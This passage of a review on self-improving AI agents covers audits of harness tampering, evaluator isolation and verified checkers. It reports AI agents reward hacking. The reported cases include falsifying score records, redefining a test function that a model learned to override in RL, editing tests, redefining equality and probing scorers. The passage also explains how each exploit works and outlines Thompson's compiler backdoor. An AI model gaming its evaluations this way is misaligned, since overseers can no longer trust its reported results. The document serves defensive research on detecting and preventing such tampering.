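People can read two modifications closely, but a long run produces too much code to review this way. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tested whether language models could review it instead, then used one to examine the published records of five systems. An agent's *harness* is the code around the language model that manages its tools, memory and sequence of steps. The researchers grouped the edits from each iteration and checked each group as a whole for "harness tampering".

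They classify each case by the function of the loop in which it occurs:

- Execution covers loading, configuring and running a version of the agent.
- Evaluation turns what the agent produced into scores or judgements.
- Selection decides which versions to keep.
- Recording stores versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation passes versions, records or memory on to later iterations.

They also label the case with one of seven obligations that the edit breaks. The examples below apply these to the sorting loop.

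| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Timing only empty lists and treating the result as sorting speed |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | Saving 1 millisecond when the clock showed 25 |
| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the required procedure | Skipping the correctness check |
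| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within what is permitted | Reading secret test lists |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected objects keep their contents | Overwriting the test lists |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item has the right source | Storing one routine's time under another's name |
| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing | Averaging only over the lists that finished |

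In the researchers' example, two lines hidden in a large and otherwise harmless change replace the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the system saves it. This example is labelled recording and representational fidelity. Under the same scheme, H59's false claims would be labelled recording and provenance. Removing the markers is harder to classify because it could count as a breach of procedure, completeness or a protected object.

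Wang and colleagues introduce harness tampering as a way of raising measured performance without improving the agent, but their working definition is broader. It depends only on differences in the code and requires neither an intention to cheat nor any benefit to the new version. An edit that accidentally drops a log entry can therefore count even if it has no effect on the score. The audit covers such edits as well as those that raise the recorded score by altering the evaluator, its inputs or its records.

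### Testing the auditors

Real code changes have no verified labels, so the researchers created cases with known answers. They took recorded changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows, and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert one to five pairs of edits into each change. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and appeared to do the same job, but only one broke an obligation. GPT 5.6 Sol wrote both edits, so an auditor could not succeed just by recognising its style. The researchers also checked part of the collection by hand.

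In the first test, with 1,765 samples, the auditor judged whether specified lines were tampering. In the second, with 1,801 samples, it had to find the tampering itself. The table gives accuracy in the first test, then four results from the second. A tampered edit that the auditor missed counts as an error in the last two columns.

| Auditor | Accuracy on specified lines | Tampered edits found | Benign edits flagged | Correct function | Correct obligation |
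|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | 53.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | 40.2% | 46.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | 43.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | 49.2% | 61.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | 35.0% | 40.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | 26.4% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | 15.2% | 16.4% |
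| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | 7.8% | 13.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | 49.7% | 59.2% |
| fastText, a simple text classifier | 56.2% | 31.3% | 9.5% | – | – |
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

The best auditors usually recognise tampering when someone points to the lines, but they are less reliable at finding it themselves and much less reliable at naming what is wrong. Training the small Qwen model raised the share of tampering it found from 48.2% to 83.4%, but the trained model also flagged almost as many benign edits. Wang and colleagues suggest using it for a first screening, although a flag from this model is almost no evidence that an edit is tampering.

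A GPT model wrote the test cases, which might have favoured auditors from the same family, but Claude Opus 5 still had the highest accuracy on specified lines. Wang and colleagues chose GPT 5.6 Luna for the main audit because of its price. The second test cost about $8 with Luna and $244 with Sol.

### Five systems

The audit covered the main published runs of four self-improving systems and ScientistOne, an automated research system. ScientistOne's agents edit the workspaces and settings of their tasks, but the system does not evolve its own harness. The marker removal happened in a side experiment, so the audit's results probably do not include it.

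| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Average findings in final best agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | 0.3 |

The types of finding also differed between systems. In HyperAgents, 59% concerned evaluation and half concerned procedural integrity. Execution was the most common function in ADAS, which evolves the designs of agents, and recording was prominent in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Provenance made up 48% of AFlow's findings. Wang and colleagues conclude that a check aimed at one function or obligation would miss much of the tampering. That seems sensible, but the exact percentages deserve little weight because Luna assigned the labels, and in the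 seeded test it named the right function for only about half of the tampered edits it found.

### How early edits survive

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents, a new agent starts with its parent's code and edits it. Each edit therefore passes to all of that agent's descendants until a later edit removes it. If an edit raises the recorded score, it also makes the agent more likely to become a parent. Even an edit with no effect on the score can spread, because descendants inherit it along with any useful changes in the same code.

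An early edit can also affect later ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, modifications are based on an agent's evaluation logs, so an edit that distorts those logs can misdirect later modifications. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that when agents modify their own tools or workflows, a misleading signal can affect future behaviour as well as a single output.

To measure persistence, Wang and colleagues identified the best agent by each system's own criterion, traced its ancestors and counted the findings it still carried. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. AFlow and ScientistOne ran for at most 20 iterations, which left less time for findings to accumulate, and some final agents in these two systems had no findings in their ancestry. The published records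 of ADAS are too incomplete to trace its agents' ancestry. Partly for this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend preserving the initial agent, the history of updates, the evaluator's version, and both adopted and rejected candidates.

The averages of 5.2 and 3.5 could have arisen without selection favouring tampering. HyperAgents had 0.94 findings per iteration, so a line of five or six typical modifications would accumulate about 5.2 if nothing removed them. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, three modifications would be enough to reach 3.5. If the best agents' lines of descent were longer than this, they carried fewer findings than their number of modifications would predict. Showing that tampering helped agents succeed would require comparing successful lines with unsuccessful ones of the same length.

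### What the rates can support

Luna found 74.9% of the seeded tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign controls. It is tempting to use these figures to correct the rates for whole iterations. If they applied to iterations, the true share with tampering would be:

```
(share flagged − 0.063) / (0.749 − 0.063)
```

This correction gives 17% for AFlow, 83% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 98% for HyperAgents and an impossible 114% for ADAS. It fails because Luna's error rates apply to single edits, whereas an iteration can contain many. Each additional edit gives the auditor another chance to find real tampering or raise a false alarm.

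False alarms could have a large effect on the reported rates. If an iteration contained 10 harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a flag, the auditor would flag the iteration 48% of the time. With 20 edits, the figure would be 73%, almost the same as the rate reported for HyperAgents. The true rates could be higher or lower than the reported ones. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms than the benign controls, which deliberately resembled tampering, and Luna also missed a quarter of the seeded cases. Comparisons between systems are uncertain too, because systems that make larger changes in each iteration may have higher rates for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues inspected only a sample of Luna's findings by hand.

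The rates also do not show how much of any system's improvement was false. The evaluator in HyperAgents was outside the editable program, so a fault in an agent's own performance tracker, for instance, would not necessarily have affected the official score. Zhang and colleagues also found that the agents improved on tasks not used for selection. The agents' score on the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which they had not seen in training, rose from 0.084 to 0.267.

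The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains also carried over to another benchmark and another model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent. When the researchers replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the initial agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. Falsified records in the original run could not easily have produced these results, although they could still have inflated some of that run's scores.

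In the audit, an imperfect auditor found apparent breaches of integrity in all five systems, and some persisted for dozens of iterations. The findings do not show how often agents cheated, whether they intended to, or how much they gained. Researchers could estimate the gain by reversing the flagged edits in a final agent, running both versions under the original evaluator, and comparing each result with the score the loop had recorded.

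## Keeping the evaluator out of the candidate's reach

Eurisko's H59 and the agent that removed its own markers both raised their scores by changing records they could write to. The usual defence is to run each candidate in a sandbox, accept only data from it, and compute the verdict elsewhere. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary loop that uses this defence for agents that prove theorems.

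### From submission to verdict

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Each agent in the loop receives a theorem, asks a language model for a proof and returns the result. The mutable workspace holds the agent's workflow, prompts and tools, and the code that proposes the next changes to them. The trusted runtime holds Lean, the evaluation code, the benchmark and the checks on what the agents return.

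A new agent first has to pass a smoke test, which shows that its code runs and returns an answer in the right form. This admits the agent to the evaluation but adds nothing to its score. In simplified form, the runtime then does the following for each theorem:

```
copy  = copy_of(workspace)
reply = run_in_worker(copy, theorem, limit = 1200 seconds)
proof = reply.proof_body              # reply.ok is ignored

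if has_top_level_command(proof) or has_placeholder(proof):
    solved = False
else:
    solved = trusted_lean(theorem.statement, proof)

record(agent, theorem, solved)        # outside the workspace
```

Copying the workspace stops one evaluation from affecting the next. An agent that ran in the original workspace could leave files that change its result on a later theorem. It could also edit itself during the evaluation, so that the version in the archive was no longer the one that earned the score.

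The copy runs in a separate worker process, and the trusted parent process never imports or executes the agent's code. Code that shares a process with the scorer can often replace the scorer's functions or change its variables in memory. The runtime can also kill the separate process when the time limit expires.

The worker returns an "ok" flag, the text of the proof, and a *proof context*, which records the lemmas and subgoals behind the proof. Returning data instead of live program objects blocks a trick that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) observed in *ImpossibleBench*. Some coding models returned an object whose own equality test always gave "true", so any comparison with the expected answer succeeded. If the parent receives plain text or numbers, it compares them using its own operators. The format should be simple, such as JSON, because loading some formats, including Python's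 pickle, can itself run code.

The runtime then checks the proof itself by combining the original theorem statement with the returned proof and running the result through its own fixed copy of Lean. It ignores the "ok" flag, since an agent could otherwise score by always setting it to true.

An agent might still pass with an unfinished proof. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" or "admit" in place of a missing step, and the file still compiles with only a warning. The runtime therefore rejects any proof that contains either word. It also rejects top-level commands, which introduce new theorems and definitions in a Lean file, because an agent could use one to introduce an unrelated, easier theorem and prove that instead. These checks assume that Lean is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong proof.

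The runtime also checks the proof context. Agents may lay it out as a tree, a graph or a table, but the runtime marks an item as solved only if its Lean evidence passes the trusted check. Li and colleagues log the quality of these contexts without rewarding it, so a false entry would not raise an agent's score, but it would mislead anyone reading the context to learn how the agent proved the theorem.

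The runtime, not the agent, records the verdict, which prevents the kind of false record that H59 created. The runtime also guards its own files and the verifier's settings by reverting or rejecting any change it detects and logging it. This protection is weaker than file permissions that prevent changes, because it works only when the runtime detects the change.

Li and colleagues claim that these measures make success hard, not impossible, to fake. Their experiments measure how well the agents prove theorems and how the agents' workflows evolve. The team did not switch off the protections one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

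### When the test and the candidate share a process

A deliberately flawed training environment shows what can happen without a separate process. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded answers more likely. The environment defined a function called `run_tests()`, loaded the model's answer into the same program and then called the function. With the sorting example, it would look like this:

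```
def run_tests():                          # the environment's version
    assert sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]

load(answer)                              # the model's code
run_tests()                               # runs the latest definition
```

In Python, a new definition of a function replaces an earlier one with the same name. An answer can therefore define its own `run_tests()` that does nothing, and the answer will pass regardless of what the rest of its code does. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that an answer could redefine it.

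Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole that let it replace the test function in only 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers to the evaluation problems passed the model's own version of the tests but failed the real ones. Another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the test function. Models trained without the loophole cheated in about 0% of cases. The evaluation chose the function's name at random from ten similar names, so the model had learned more than how to write one particular name.

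This experiment changed a model's weights and an evolutionary loop selects programs, but both reward whatever passes. A researcher can easily introduce the flaw by accident, just by defining the tests in a set-up block and then running the model's code in the same session. Clocks are vulnerable too. Zhong and colleagues describe an evaluation in which advanced models tricked the scoring code by replacing the function that reads the time.

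Running the candidate in a second process protects the evaluator only if the tests stay in the parent. If the runtime sends a worker both the sorting routine and the tests, then waits for the message "all passed", the routine could send that message itself. The parent should instead send the routine only the lists, time the reply with its own clock, and compare the returned lists with the right answers.

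### Enforced limits and written instructions

An easier approach is to tell the agent what it must not do. Zhong and colleagues measured how well this works by changing tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. A correct solution then fails, so any pass shows that the model has cheated. All four prompts they compared on short programming problems told the model in capital letters not to modify the tests.

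On those problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt, but only 1% of the time with a strict prompt that included an instruction to stop and explain any faulty test. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strict prompt. The loosest prompt also included a demand to pass all the tests, which made its instructions contradictory, but both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers removed that demand.

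Strict wording helped much less on SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. It lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Newer models may behave differently, but a designer could easily test an instruction on simple tasks, find that it works almost perfectly, and then rely on it where it has little effect.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) combined written rules with enforced limits. In its experiments, a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions. The agent's instruction file listed "invariants": never weaken a check to make it pass, never report a result it has not verified, and never read or write outside its workspace. The loop restored this text from its own copy before every session, which kept the agent from loosening the rules for later sessions but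 did not make it obey them.

Other limits did not depend on the agent's cooperation. The loop killed each session after 30 minutes and discarded any uncommitted work. The *held-out split*, the set of test cases that determined the final results, was stored outside the workspace, and a separate scorer used it only after the run had ended. The agent measured its progress with another scorer in its workspace, which the rules prohibited it from editing. Editing that scorer would have given the agent false information about its progress, but the held-out score would still have measured the program's actual performance.

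A program with ordinary permissions can open files outside its workspace, so storing the held-out split elsewhere does not fully protect it. One of the written invariants forbids opening such files, but the operating system also has to refuse access. The workspace's starting files can also leak answers, so Liang and colleagues ran scripts that searched them for clues, such as identifiers of held-out cases or code that could recreate those cases. They were studying how different value statements affect agents, so their results do not show how often an agent would break an invariant.

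### An evaluator behind a gateway

In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without an enforced boundary. In their system, AEvo, one agent writes candidates and a second, the meta-agent, changes the first agent's instructions and tools between sessions. Neither agent is supposed to see inside the evaluator or write official scores. Both use the evaluator through a command-line gateway, a single command that takes a program and returns its score, whether it is valid and how many evaluations remain.

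One task was to make a program run in as few cycles as possible on a simulated processor. The full system reached 1,138 cycles in 100 rounds without reward hacking. Three further runs omitted the harness, which contained the protected evaluator. One reached a valid result of 1,167 cycles. The other two turned to reward hacking and produced no valid result.

Two of the three runs without the harness hacked the reward, while none of the three runs that kept the harness but lacked the meta-agent's written guidance did. This supports isolating the evaluator only weakly. The harness also organised the candidates, logs and search history, so removing it changed more than access to the evaluator. The sample is also small. If hacking were equally likely with and without the harness, two cases among these six runs would both fall in the group without it about one time in five.

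The paper's appendix also shows how a practical fix can weaken a boundary. The sandbox around the first agent made the main score database read-only, so the agent saved its evaluations in a local database in its own workspace. After the session, the meta-agent ran a script that copied the rows, including the scores, into the main database. The script did not recompute the scores, so it would have copied any false ones. The researchers report no reward hacking in the full system, but this route relied on the first agent not altering its local scores. The rows also contained each program's code, so the harness could have rerun the programs and recorded its own results.

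The selection step in *AgentGA* (2026) reads scores from the agent's workspace by design, so it needs the same kind of safeguard.

### Read access and write access

Protecting a test from edits does not keep it secret, so designers have to set read and write access separately. Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access on their impossible SWE-bench tasks:

- With full access, agents could read and edit the tests.
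- With read-only access, they could see the tests, and the evaluator undid any edits before scoring.
- With hidden tests, they could do neither.

Making the tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. It did not stop models from writing special cases for the test inputs or redefining equality. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. A model is unlikely to satisfy a wrong test it has never seen, so the low rate does not show that the models had become more honest.

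The agent that proposes changes and the candidate that runs can also have different access rights. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models improve the code around an agent. The model making the changes may read validation results, but it may write only to the code it is improving and to a scratch area. When that code runs, it receives a read-only snapshot of itself, the public task and an isolated workspace, but never the answers, the scorer or the held-out data. The held-out evaluation begins only after the system has frozen the chosen version, so no edit can make use of the result.

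A candidate can benefit from knowing how its scorer works, even without the answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked. Designers should therefore restrict access to the scorer's code as well as the answers, and should not rely on secrecy alone.

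### The costs of isolation

Isolation makes evaluation slower because the system has to copy files, start processes and repeat checks that the agent may already have run. In the Lean experiments, compiling and checking proofs took up much of the running time, along with long calls to the language model. Measuring speed from outside a process also adds noise. If a sorting routine needs 25 milliseconds, starting its process could take longer than the sorting. The runtime can reduce this noise by starting the timer after the process is ready and sending many lists at once.

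Agents also get less useful feedback. SEAL's hidden audit, for instance, returns only "accept" or "reject". More feedback helps both honest work and cheating. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions and reported which tests had failed, the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, while cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Letting models stop and ask for human help reduced cheating on that set from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with only a small loss on ordinary tasks, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

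Strict boundaries make debugging harder too, because a blocked action can look like an ordinary bug. AEvo had to instruct the agent not to waste evaluations confirming that the database was read-only. The Lean runtime prohibits agents from starting further processes, which broke the lemma-finding tools one agent had evolved. A descendant without those tools solved only 13.2% of its benchmark, compared with about 37% for the original agent on the first version of the benchmark. The ban may not explain the whole drop, since the descendant also had a simpler workflow. An error message that names the broken rule can save some debugging effort without revealing anything about the tests.

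### What must be fixed

The checklist below covers what candidates must not be able to change during a comparison. Designers should test each protection by submitting a harmless candidate that tries to get around it.

Fixing a random seed does not always make results repeatable. Li and colleagues used a fixed seed and the language model's least random setting, but the model's output still varied on borderline problems, so close comparisons also need repeated runs.

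| Item | What to fix | What a candidate could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The scorer, verifier, clock, libraries and settings, all at recorded versions | Replace the test function or the clock |
| Data | The test inputs and expected answers, stored where candidates cannot write and, if secret, cannot read | Overwrite difficult cases or copy the answers |
| Thresholds | The pass mark, numerical tolerance and allowance for noise | Lower the standard until it passes |
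| Random seeds | The seeds for the tests, chosen by the runtime and shared by the candidate and the incumbent | Choose an easy set of cases |
| Time limits | The limit and the process that enforces it, including for any further processes the candidate starts | Take more computing time than its rivals or stall the loop |
| Score records | The link between each score and the exact version that earned it, with only the runtime able to add entries | Invent a score or take credit for another candidate's |
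| Selection rule | The rules for acceptance, ties, retries and choosing parents | Become the incumbent or a parent without earning it |

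## Specifying what a verifier accepts

Isolation protects the verifier's standard even if that standard is bad, so the designer also has to decide what counts as an acceptable answer. In the Lean runtime, an untrusted proposer returns an answer with evidence that it is right, and a small checker accepts it only if the evidence shows that the answer meets a fixed specification. This pattern suits many other tasks, and the proposer can be a language model, a random search or even an attacker.

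### Checking without solving

Suppose the sorting routine returns each sorted list together with the position that every number had in the input:

```
input     = [30, 10, 20]
output    = [10, 20, 30]
positions = [1, 2, 0]        # counting from 0
```

The checker confirms that the output is in ascending order, that the positions 0, 1 and 2 each appear once, and that every output number matches the input number at its stated position. The check takes a few lines of code and involves no sorting, while the sorting routine that produced the output could be thousands of lines long and impossible to follow.

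This check covers one list at a time. There are 2^640 possible lists of ten 64-bit numbers, so no test can try them all, but a proof about the routine's code can cover every one. Such a proof often uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. For a routine that builds up a sorted section at the front of the list, the invariant could be "the first i numbers are in order, and the whole list is a rearrangement of the input". The checker must confirm that the invariant is true before the loop starts, that one pass through the loop keeps it true, and that it implies the required result once i reaches the length of the list. These three checks are short, but finding the routine and a suitable invariant may take many attempts.

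A checker, like the gates in Moser and colleagues' proof, cannot decide correctly about every possible program, so it rejects anything the evidence does not establish.

George Necula and Peter Lee developed *proof-carrying code* on this principle at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It allowed an operating system to accept a small program from an unknown source, such as a filter for network packets, and run it at full speed inside its core. The supplier attached a proof that the program used only the memory it was allowed to use. The operating system worked out from the code what the proof had to establish, then checked the proof. If someone altered the program on the way, either the check failed or the altered program was still safe.

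Proof assistants, which help people write and check mathematical proofs, also rely on small checkers. In LCF, which Robin Milner and others built in the 1970s, only a few functions could create a theorem, and each applied a basic rule of logic. Users could add complex search procedures, and bugs in them might waste time but could not produce a false theorem. Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq) have a similar core, the *kernel*, which checks the finished proof. The trusted computing base includes the kernel but not the software that finds the proof.

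### A specification for sorting

If a specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a sorting function to illustrate formal verification, and the only condition it describes for the function's output is that it is sorted. That is harmless in an illustration, but an evolutionary loop that rewards speed would favour the routine that returns an empty list.

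Some obvious repairs also fail:

| Routine | In order | In order, same length | In order, same distinct values | In order, rearrangement of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Returns as many zeros as there are inputs | accepted | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Sorts, but drops repeated numbers | accepted | rejected | accepted | rejected |
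| Sorts correctly | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |

Requiring both the same length and the same distinct values is still not enough, because a routine could turn [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2]. The full specification is:

```
for every neighbouring pair:  output[i] ≤ output[i+1]
for every value v:            v appears equally often in input and output
```

For any list of numbers, exactly one output meets both conditions. But a routine could take a year to produce that output, or copy the list to a public file, and still meet the specification. If the specification covers only what the routine returns, even a routine that never finishes meets it, so many verifiers also require a proof that the routine terminates. A specification usually also states which inputs it covers, and if a mistake there excludes every input, any routine passes.

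### Wrong specifications and faulty checkers

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts an output that breaks its specification, and *complete* if it accepts every output that meets the specification. A verifier can have both properties and still apply the wrong specification.

When the specification is wrong, even a perfect checker accepts useless answers such as the empty list. A proof cannot reveal the mistake because it shows only that an answer meets the specification as written. Designers can look for mistakes by submitting known bad answers, like those in the table, and checking that the verifier rejects them.

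An unsound checker accepts answers that violate a correct specification. This has happened even in mature tools such as Rocq, whose developers keep a public list of bugs that made it possible to prove false statements. In one case, a fast evaluation routine could confuse the cases of a data type that had more than 255. A single false statement is enough to prove anything in Rocq's logic, so a search that found such a bug could pass every check. A small kernel reduces this risk, as does a second, independently written checker.

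An incomplete verifier rejects some correct programs, which may steer the search towards programs that are easy to verify. Wilf and colleagues used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs that is sound but not complete. They trained their model only on solutions that Verus accepted and avoided training methods that penalise rejected solutions, since some of those might be correct.

Even a sound checker with the right specification doesn't help if the proposer changes what is being proved. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2026) discusses agents that add proof annotations to programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Some agents changed the program instead, for instance by changing a variable's starting value, and text-based checks missed it. A stricter tool compares the structure of the original and submitted programs and allows only added annotations. On one benchmark, 76.8% of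 the results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the Dafny verifier, but only 73.7% passed with the original program intact. Lean users have similar safeguards. One command lists the axioms behind a proof, and the SafeVerify tool compares a submitted theorem with a reference statement.

### Fast code from a random search

*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) combines an evolutionary search with a formally verified checker. Secure web connections depend on multiplying and squaring large numbers modulo a prime. Experts often write the code for these operations by hand in assembly language, close to the processor's own instructions, because standard compilers produce slower code. CryptOpt starts from a program produced by Fiat Cryptography, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and searches for fast assembly code that computes the same function.

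The programs have no loops or branches, only a list of arithmetic operations. Many orders are possible, though, and the processor often has several instructions for the same operation. The search works as follows:

1. Pick a random valid order for the operations and a random suitable instruction for each.
2. Make one random change. Either move an operation, without placing it before its inputs are ready or after its result is needed, or switch to another instruction that does the same job.
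3. Run the old and new versions on the target processor and time them.
4. Keep the new version unless it is slower.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Results depend heavily on the starting point, so CryptOpt makes several short runs and continues the best one. Because the fitness score is measured time rather than a prediction from a processor model, the search adapts to new chips without extra work.

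The *equivalence checker* then compares the optimised assembly with the original program. It steps through both and records the value in each register as a formula in terms of the inputs. It rewrites every formula into a standard form. For example, it puts the terms of a sum in a fixed order, so that x + y and y + x become identical. If the outputs of both programs have the same standard form, the programs compute the same function. The team proved in Coq that the checker and its rewriting rules are correct.

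The random changes are meant to preserve the program's behaviour, so the check should normally succeed. Its purpose is to catch bugs in the optimiser, so the team did not have to prove anything about the random search. An error in the timing can make the final code slower but not incorrect. The correctness theorem still depends on Coq and on a formal description of what each processor instruction does.

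Kuepper and colleagues wrote a small checker that supports the same transformations as the optimiser, because a general-purpose solver would have been a much larger component to trust. Their checker is less complete as a result, and they think that an existing tool, CryptoLine, probably accepts some correct programs that theirs rejects.

Across nine primes and ten types of processor, the verified code was on average 1.74 times as fast as code from the GCC compiler and 1.40 times as fast as code from Clang. CryptOpt's code was also 1.04 times as fast as the hand-optimised code in a Bitcoin library, but it was not verified in that case because the team had no version of the original program that the checker could read.

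### A compiler that compiles itself

Adam Chlipala, one of CryptOpt's developers, applies the same approach to self-improvement in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*. A compiler is correct if every program it translates behaves like the original. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can also translate itself. Let C(P) be the result of compiling program P with compiler C:

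```
Proved once:    for every program P, C₀(P) behaves like P
Next version:   Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ(Cₙ)
```

Compiling C₀ with itself produces C₁, so C₁ behaves like C₀ and is also correct. By induction, the same is true of C₂ and every later version. The versions may still differ in speed and memory use, which is where the improvement comes from.

The induction covers only versions that the compiler produces by translating itself. If an evolutionary loop adds an optimisation to the compiler, the edited compiler needs its own proof. A verifier that approves its own replacement raises further problems.

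CakeML, a verified compiler, has compiled itself. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, cannot compile itself because it translates C but is written in Rocq's language. Chlipala proposes a harder version of self-compilation as a research challenge, not yet met, in which the compiler also runs a large parallel search for better code.

Self-compilation can also preserve an attack. Ken Thompson described one in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. In Chlipala's account, the attacker does the following:

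1. Change the compiler's source code so that it secretly adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles itself, it adds both of these changes to the new compiler.
3. Compile the compiler and install the result everywhere.
4. Remove both changes from the source code.

From then on, every compiler built with the installed one adds the backdoor, even though it appears in no source code. A proof about an evaluator's source code would not detect the attack, because the machine runs the compiled version. CryptOpt's theorem applies to the assembly code itself, so a compromised GCC or Clang could not corrupt the cryptographic routines by compiling them wrongly. But Coq is also a compiled program, so some trust in a compiler remains. For the same reason, the sorting loop's trusted computing base includes the interpreter that runs the evaluator.

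### What a correct answer can reveal

Chlipala also warns that a program can meet its specification and still leak secrets. One risk is *nondeterminism*, where the specification allows several answers and leaves the choice to the program. In his example, an email server is allowed to list an employee's messages in any order. A malicious server could choose the order based on what is in the boss's inbox and still meet the specification.

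Sorting has this problem when the items are more than plain numbers. If a routine sorts staff records by department, the specification above allows any order within a department. Ten people in one department can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so the routine could use their order to encode 21 bits of information about their salaries. Requiring tied records to keep their original order removes this choice.

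Any program has many correct translations, and a compiler must be free to choose among them in order to optimise. But if one compiler serves many users, the way it translates one user's program could reveal something about another's. Chlipala suggests defining a set of acceptable deterministic behaviours and letting the system choose one. In related work on timing leaks, he and his colleagues require the compiler's choice to depend only on information that is not secret.

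His other warning concerns *side channels*, which reveal information through something other than the answer. The email server might return the same list in both cases but take longer when the boss's inbox is full. Even if the total time is the same, another program on the same machine may be able to see when the server writes to memory. A specification has to cover these effects explicitly. CryptOpt's original programs never branch or choose a memory address based on a secret, and Kuepper and colleagues argue that the random changes preserve this property. Their argument is about how the optimiser works, and is separate from the proof that the code computes the right function.

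### Hard constraints with a soft score

Few agents have a specification as complete as the one for sorting. SEVerA, a system that evolves agents, combines a partial specification with an ordinary performance score. Let D be the training examples, f an agent, and Loss a measure of how badly f does on an example:

```
minimise    the average of Loss(x, f(x)) over the examples x in D
subject to  for every valid input x, f(x) meets the specification
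```

The constraint must hold for every valid input, not only for the examples used to compute the score. A language model writes candidate agents in Dafny, and the Dafny verifier rejects any that it cannot prove meet the constraint. The system then tunes the models inside the remaining agents to improve the score and uses the results to guide the next candidates.

Nobody can prove much about the output of a language model, so each model call inside an agent has a guard that requests up to five answers and returns the first that meets a stated condition. If none does, the guard runs a simple fallback program that the verifier has already proved to meet the condition. The proof therefore holds whatever the model produces, even after tuning.

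In one example, the task is to recover a formula from noisy data. The formula must be at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1 and at least √x for larger x. SEVerA rejects the candidate ax + b with both parameters between 0 and 1, because it equals 0 everywhere when both are 0. It accepts a·x^d with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8, because every such formula satisfies both bounds. Tuning then finds a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which is very close to the true formula, √(1.23x).

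The table gives results for the underlying model alone, SEVerA without the constraints, and the full system. In the Dafny tasks, the agent must add annotations without changing the program. In the customer-service tasks, each action must follow company policy.

| Task | Model alone: solved / violations | Without constraints: solved / violations | SEVerA: solved / violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, HumanEvalDafny | 73.7% / 8.1% | 84.8% / 5.1% | 97.0% / 0% |
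| Dafny, DafnyBench | 68.7% / 10.3% | 79.2% / 7.9% | 89.1% / 0% |
| Customer service, retail | 11.3% / 76.3% | 49.4% / 10.3% | 53.6% / 0% |
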